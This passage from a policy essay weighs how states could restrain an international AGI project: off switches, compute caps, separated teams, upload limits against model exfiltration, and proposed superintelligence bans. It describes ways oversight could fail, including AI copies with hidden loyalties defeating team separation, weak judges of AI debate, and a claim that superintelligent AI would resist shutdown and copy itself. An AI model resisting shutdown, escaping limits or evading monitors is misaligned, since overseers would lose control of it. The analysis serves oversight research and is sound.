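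A shutdown does little if the model is also running elsewhere. As Colgan and colleagues note, running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how widely models could spread before an international off switch became infeasible. It also raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use the switch against other AI systems. Inspectors would therefore have to look for stray copies before an emergency, and keep the switch's controls off any network the project's AI could reach.

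### A service that nobody dares to stop

A working switch deters nobody if the states depend too much on the AI to shut it down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) at least takes this problem into account. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents, such as interference with a shutdown command or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler steps, such as slowing the system down or moving its users to an earlier version. A company could appeal, but asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

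Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers only companies that offer their AI to others, so it would not cover a laboratory that kept its best model entirely to itself. It would also give control of the switch to the executive, which might be the organization that needs checking. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when. In late November the bill had not passed, though Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

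Governments can already cut off access to AI by other means. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that US export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models a month before the bill. Countries that rely on a foreign project could lose access in the same way, so they have their own reasons to keep a backup.

The treaty states could practice a shutdown by turning off one data center for a day every few months, without warning the director. They would learn whether the switch worked and which hospitals could not cope without the data center. A government that had never done this would have to guess about both in a crisis.

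### Caps on computing

Forethought's draft treaty forbids members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. A chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 32,000 years to reach this limit, and 100,000 of them would take 116 days. An installation of that size is hard to hide, and inspectors can count its chips without understanding the model.

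But this cap applies only to training outside the project. It protects the project's monopoly and leaves the director free to train something much larger. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. To restrain her, the states would need a second cap on the project itself, with a vote before each larger run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a government-run project, where a board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse permission to train a new model or to give an existing one wider permissions.

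A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, then after two years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing. The states would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would need experts to tell them how far. A cap on training doesn't restrict what the director does with a finished model, including running millions of copies to do research.

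Chips might one day enforce such caps themselves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose tamper-proof limits on the number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that unlock a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down. For now, inspection is more practical. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated data-center inspections and tracking of chip shipments as technically ready, but judged that controls built into chips had no working prototypes.

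Even finished chips would need checking, because somebody could tamper with them in the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests testing one in every thousand chips, chosen at random. If 1,000 chips had a hidden flaw, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of them.

### Bans on certain uses

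Banning a use of computation is harder than limiting the amount. Aarne and Petrie point out that whether a computation is malicious often depends on what someone later does with the result. A simulation of a virus might help to design a vaccine or a weapon, and the chip performs the same arithmetic either way. Aarne and Petrie would therefore combine simple rules in the chips with inspections to cover what the chips cannot detect.

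Under Forethought's draft, setting the constraints on the AI's behavior is a major decision, and those constraints should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. These constraints do not restrain a director who can retrain the model, unless retraining requires the approval of six founders. Even then, someone has to check whether the training worked, which is the same task as looking for a secret loyalty.

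A ban becomes a structural limit only if the organization lacks something it would need to break the ban. The treaty could forbid the laboratory to connect its computers to any military network, or to own equipment for making DNA. Inspectors can check for a cable or a machine without understanding the AI. The director could still pass a weapon design to someone who had the equipment.

### Permission that runs out

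With an expiry date, the director needs enough votes to continue the project, rather than critics needing enough votes to stop it, so delay and deadlock work against her. Forethought calls its treaty interim and wants permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but it does not say what happens if the states fail to agree. If the old terms continued, the US would have little reason to accept terms less favorable to it.

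A dominant member sometimes accepts limits on its power, as the US did in Intelsat. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American representative a majority of the votes. The permanent agreements of 1971 limited any member to 40 percent. But the US had far less at stake in satellites than it would have in AGI.

The effectiveness of expiry dates also depends on what voters know. The law behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records had an expiry date, but Congress extended the law several times while the public knew nothing of the program. After Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, the provision lapsed at its next deadline, in June 2015, and Congress replaced it with a law that ended bulk collection.

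*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealed AI chips with a second processor that enforces rules, which a group of states could set together. In Aarne and Petrie's version, every major state must sign each new set of rules, and the rules expire after, for example, three months. The chips then lock unless the states renew the rules. This would force regular decisions, but one state could demand concessions by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could do great harm by refusing, because everyone else's chips would lock.

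Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the old rules when the states cannot agree on new ones. That creates another loophole, since a majority could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for a hidden data center. They also suggest always permitting small computations as a fallback, so that ordinary users could still do some computing during a dispute, but early versions of the technology probably could not support this.

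### Separate teams to build, test and deploy

Shamir gives the example of a company that requires three executives to sign each check, so that a dishonest one needs two accomplices. The treaty project could similarly have one team build a model, another test it, and a third control the computers that make it available. The third team would release a model only if the testers had digitally signed it, and could check the signature without understanding the model.

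Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who manage risks from those who measure them, because managers have a reason to report success. At set checkpoints, development would continue only after the project had made a positive case that the next stage was safe. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision would have a formal way to resolve the dispute, and a representative could speak for them without revealing their names.

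AI could make this separation ineffective. Suppose a breach needs one willing person in each of three teams, and the director has a 10 percent chance of finding one in any given team. If the teams are independent, her chance of finding all three is 0.1 percent. If copies of the same AI do the work in all three, one hidden loyalty in that AI may be enough, and her chance could be close to 10 percent. Inspectors would have to check who can change each team's AI as well as who is on the organization chart. The director should also have no power to appoint or dismiss the testers, because otherwise their signature would soon provide little assurance.

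### Several projects instead of one

Competing projects can check one another without giving any single overseer more power. Each has the skill to test the others' claims and a reason to expose their faults. If one fails, its customers can switch to another, so it is easier to shut down. The states would still have to watch for secret agreements between the projects, and for one project getting so far ahead that the others could no longer judge its work.

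Forethought still favors a monopoly, at least for a short time. A project with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous point, whereas competing projects would fear falling behind. It would also have fewer copies of the weights to protect. Forethought holds this view tentatively, and one of its main worries is concentration of power, which it warned about in its paper on AI-enabled coups.

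The proposal leaves room for a compromise in which the international project hires more than one company to build its AI. Two contractors with separate staff, models and data centers could test each other's work while the treaty kept outside rivals away. But dividing the computing power would reduce the lead that is supposed to make pauses possible. If the project had three times as much computing power as its largest outside rival and split it equally among three contractors, each would have only as much as that rival. With ten times as much, each would still have more than three times the rival's amount. The states could therefore use this check and keep a lead only if their joint lead were already very large.

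## Whether such limits must replace monitoring

When two contractors disagree about whether a model is safe, the states still have to decide which to believe. A divided key requires no such judgement, because it works even if nobody outside the laboratory understands the model it protects. This suggests a more radical policy, in which states would stop trying to monitor an organization once it has superhuman AI and rely on limits instead.

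### Why the usual checks might fail together

Rost argues that transparency, answerability and sanctions can make up for one another's weaknesses at a central bank. He argues that they would fail together if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance. Overseers who couldn't evaluate a superhuman AI's work couldn't use what it disclosed, judge its explanations or tell when it deserved a penalty.

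Suppose each of the three checks misses 20 percent of breaches. If they fail independently, 0.8 percent of breaches (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If they always fail together, 20 percent get past, and a fourth check that needed the same ability would not lower that figure.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives another reason to prefer limits. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as unchecked power to interfere in someone's life. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, a director whom nobody could stop would dominate the nine states even if she kept every rule for ten years. Monitoring would not end that domination, because it shows what she has done and Pettit's test concerns what she could do. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer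 reply that power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If they are right, monitoring helps whenever it makes a breach less likely.

Neither argument shows that states could do without monitoring, because limits might depend on the same missing ability. Rost mentions constraints that would hold however capable the agent is, but only as a possible starting point for new theory. He expects limits on an AI's mandate to erode too. He also thinks better technology might restore accountability, for example by showing people how an AI reached a decision. Pettit's remedy is for citizens to share control over those in power, but they cannot contest a decision they don't know about.

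### What changes when people are in charge

Rost is writing about an AI that governs, but the treaty project has a human director, and penalties work much better on her than on a machine. She can lose her job, her savings or her freedom. Rost considers sanctions the most tractable part of accountability, but notes that replacing an official has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. The director's advantage also comes from the AI, so without access to it she is no more capable than any other former official.

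The assembly can dismiss the director without understanding her work, just as parliaments remove ministers they no longer trust. But dismissal deters breaches only if a breach makes it more likely. If the assembly had a 20 percent chance of dismissing any director, whether or not she broke the rules, breaking them would not increase her risk. Overseers who cannot evaluate the work can therefore remove a director from power, but they will have trouble deterring her successor from breaking the rules.

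Suing or jailing the director could be difficult, because international organizations and their staff usually have immunity from national courts for official acts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and started an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, but an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. The treaty would have to waive this immunity in advance.

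Rost's doubts about transparency and answerability apply only partly here. Investigators can prove that a member state paid the director even if they don't understand the research it paid for. But if she approves a plan because her AI recommended it and cannot explain why, questioning her will not reveal the reasons for it. The more decisions she makes this way, the more closely the project resembles Rost's case, even though she signs every order.

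Rost also grants that several AI systems with different objectives might check one another, which could change his conclusions about domination and the danger of relying on a single system. Many copies of one model would not count as such systems. Rival systems would help most when one of them could point to something people can check, such as an unlisted data center. If they only disagreed about whether a research plan was safe, the overseers would have to judge a debate, and Engels and colleagues estimated that a much weaker judge's accuracy would be close to chance.

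### Who checks the limits

Limits can fail without anyone noticing. In December 2018, employees of Postbank, the banking arm of South Africa's post office, printed its master encryption key on ordinary paper. Banks normally split such a key among several people so that no employee sees all of it. According to internal documents obtained by the country's *Sunday Times*, thieves used the key for more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions over the following year. They stole about $3.2 million, and the bank had to replace 12 million cards.

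The treaty project's key could fail in the same way. Each founder can check that it still has its share, but not whether an unencrypted copy of the model exists elsewhere. Suppose a limit has a 5 percent chance each year of failing unnoticed. If nobody checks it, it has a 40 percent chance of failing within ten years. If inspectors check it every year, find 90 percent of failures and repair them, the chance that it is broken at any given moment stays below 6 percent. Some failures, such as the theft of a model, cannot be repaired.

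James Madison argued against relying on written limits in *Federalist No. 48* (1788), where he called them "parchment barriers". One of his examples was Pennsylvania, whose constitution restricted the legislature and set up a Council of Censors to check whether it had obeyed. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found many violations, including laws passed before the bills had been printed for the public to read. *Federalist No. 50* adds that the council's rulings did not appear to have changed the legislature's behavior. Pennsylvania therefore had both written limits and monitoring, and together they were not enough. Madison's remedy in *Federalist No. 51* was to give each branch the means and the motive to resist the others.

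Physical limits are stronger than written rules, because a director can't ignore a missing key the way a legislature can ignore a clause. But the people who hold the key must still be willing to withhold it, and someone has to check them too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves, which seems to require an endless series of guards. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz argued that the series can end if it reaches people who will enforce the rules for their own reasons, such as ethical conviction.

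The states in the treaty project are promising monitors because eight of them would have a selfish reason to object if the ninth obtained a secret copy of the AI. But a director with superhuman AI might work out what each state would accept in return for silence. Using AI inspectors would not remove the need for monitoring either, because someone would have to check them.

The guards could also abuse their position. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any group strong enough to protect people from domination could dominate them itself. If four founders can block the key, they can also threaten to block it until they get something they want.

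### Limits backed by a short list of facts

A combined approach uses limits to contain the damage and monitoring to confirm that the limits are intact. Inspectors would check a short list of simple physical facts, such as the number and location of chips and which cables leave the building, instead of trying to judge all of the project's work.

Arms control has worked this way. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI in early 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, one speaker cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as imperfect but useful precedents. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Up to thirty American inspectors stayed at a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it. The first stage of a permitted missile closely resembled that of a banned one, so the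 inspectors also used X-ray equipment. They needed to know the size and shape of a banned missile, but not how to build one.

Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The treaty therefore needed monitoring for as long as its limit was in force.

If the treaty project had three data centers and the inspectors checked 20 facts at each one every week, each of the sixty inspectors would have one check to do a week, instead of thousands of log entries to review a day. They could do each check thoroughly and repeat it with different people.

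Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) describes a limit that suits this approach. A large model takes up far more space than the text it writes, so a slow outgoing connection can carry the text but would take very long to carry the model. At a gigabyte a day, the connection could carry well over 100 million words of text daily, but removing a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days, or less if the model were compressed. Inspectors could confirm the limit by examining the cables and the equipment that enforces it.

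Even seemingly simple facts can be hard to establish. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalls in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. A law passed that year barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, but England had no general register of births until 1837, so surgeons had to judge a child's age by appearance. One dentist proposed using teeth. Similarly, a count of chips would be worth little without a reliable record of how many chips the factories had made.

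The short list also misses any harm that doesn't change the listed facts. A ten-page memorandum on how to defeat a rival's air defenses could be sent over even the narrowest connection. The combined approach is therefore safe only if the states could tolerate the worst the project might do within its limits. Otherwise they would have to tighten the limits and give up some of the benefits.

### Why the limits would have to come early

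States may find it easiest to agree on limits before they know who would gain from having none. Suppose sole control of the AI would be worth 100 to the state that obtained it and −30 to each of the others. Without limits, a state with a one-in-nine chance of obtaining control expects 1/9 × 100 − 8/9 × 30, or about −16. It would prefer limits that prevent anyone from taking control, which leave it at zero. If its chance exceeded 23 percent, it would prefer no limits. The United States may already think its chance is higher, which would help explain why Forethought doubts that it would accept shutdown switches controlled by other countries.

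The Lords debate included an encouraging example. In 1984 a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and Parliament made the limit law in 1990. Nobody could keep an embryo alive that long at the time, so the rule did not restrict researchers' work. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for almost 14 days. Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to research beyond the limit. Researchers had accepted the limit for decades, but began to question it once it restricted what they could do.

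Rost draws a similar lesson from the financial crisis of 2008. Governments strengthened supervision afterwards but gave the new Financial Stability Board no enforcement power. He attributes the reforms' weakness partly to the same imbalance of power that had made the old system fragile. An organization with superhuman AI would have even more influence over reforms made after a disaster.

He also expects a successful AI authority's mandate to grow, and the same could happen to the project. Legislatures may give the project new tasks because the first ones went well, so its rules should be hard to amend. A crisis may push it beyond its mandate, so the states should agree on emergency procedures beforehand. An independent body would have to rule on any unclear boundaries. The states could write these provisions more easily before the project had any successes.

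Early promises do not hold by themselves. Rome gave its dictators full power for up to six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks such limits worked because a dictator's advantage was small and the people around him expected him to step down. Sulla and Julius Caesar, who had armies loyal to them, later held the office without the six-month limit. Supporters of early limits therefore want them built into the project's hardware and key arrangements from the beginning, not only written into the treaty. Some limits, such as computing caps, would still have to be revised.

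### Not building such AI

States could also forbid anyone to build superhuman AI, in case monitoring fails and limits do not hold. Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed this in September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Sanders and Casar summarize their American bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The table compares their summary with ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the bill Sobel introduced.

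| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI that it would ban | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Other restrictions | A ban on pursuing automated AI research, and precautions against improving skills such as hacking and manipulation | A pause in advanced AI development until a new agency has set rules |
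| Monitoring | Designated suppliers of computing power record who uses it, how much and, if they know, for what | The agency monitors leading systems at every stage |
| Maximum penalty for individuals | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |

The British definition depends on whether human authorities could still do their jobs, but its list of authorities leaves out Parliament, the courts and regulators, so an AI that could defeat only the people who oversee the government would not count. The main prohibitions also bind the Crown, so the government could not legally build an AI that meets the definition. A project with strong structural limits might argue that its AI could not defeat the police from inside the laboratory. A court would then have to decide whether the definition covers what the AI could do if it got out.

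Sobel argues in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody will control a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods, because it will resist shutdown and copy itself. It would therefore threaten the country that built it as much as any other. He has also proposed a legal power to shut dangerous AI down, but says it would have limits. He cites Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Irving's view carries some weight because he has spent years on methods for supervising such systems. Sobel's prediction that control is impossible goes further than the evidence, which comes from much weaker systems.

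Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, where opponents of sweeping restrictions often argue that China would continue while the United States slowed down.

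More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, but the government refused, saying it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A written answer of September 28 describes the government's policy as regulating most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but much less for a system that a developer never releases.

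The government has since moved closer to the bill's aim. On November 30, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That principle leaves open what a government should do if it concludes that humans cannot retain control. At the same hearing, Burnham read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). ControlAI's draft could make some of that work a crime in Britain.

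A ban would need monitoring too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding a weapons program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. An AI ban would have the advantage that finding a very large forbidden data center is easier than judging what a permitted one is doing, but this advantage would shrink if better algorithms let a small data center do the same work. Officials would also have to recognize when a permitted system was getting too close to the forbidden kind, though they would do so before the gap between their abilities and the AI's became extreme.

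### Where the four views divide

The disagreement depends partly on whether overseers with good AI could still evaluate the project's work. If they could, abandoning broad monitoring would lose a useful protection. Otherwise, the choice would depend on how well the limits held, how much harm could happen within them, and whether states could detect anyone who broke a ban.

Researchers could test some of this by planting breaches in realistic records, as the treaty states might do before relying on debate. They could then repeat the test with a wider capability gap between the AI that hides the breaches and the AI that helps the inspectors. They could also ask another team with a strong AI to defeat a divided key, or to do serious simulated harm without changing any fact on the inspectors' list.

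| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits should replace monitoring | Inspectors keep missing planted breaches, while the limits survive every attack | Limits fail in ways that only inspectors notice |
| Limits still need broad monitoring | Inspectors with AI help keep finding breaches as the gap grows | Their success falls toward zero, however much help they get |
| Limits need only a short list of checks | The attacking team cannot do serious harm without changing a listed fact | The team does it with permitted messages |
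| Nobody should build such AI | Systems escape well-designed limits, and states can find hidden data centers | Limits hold as AI improves, or secret projects escape detection |

Supporters of a ban have reason to distrust good test results, because each test can use only AI that already exists. The limits might hold against every system tested and still fail against a later one. A team could partly allow for this by giving the attackers advantages that the real project would lack, such as the full design of the locks and an accomplice among the inspectors.
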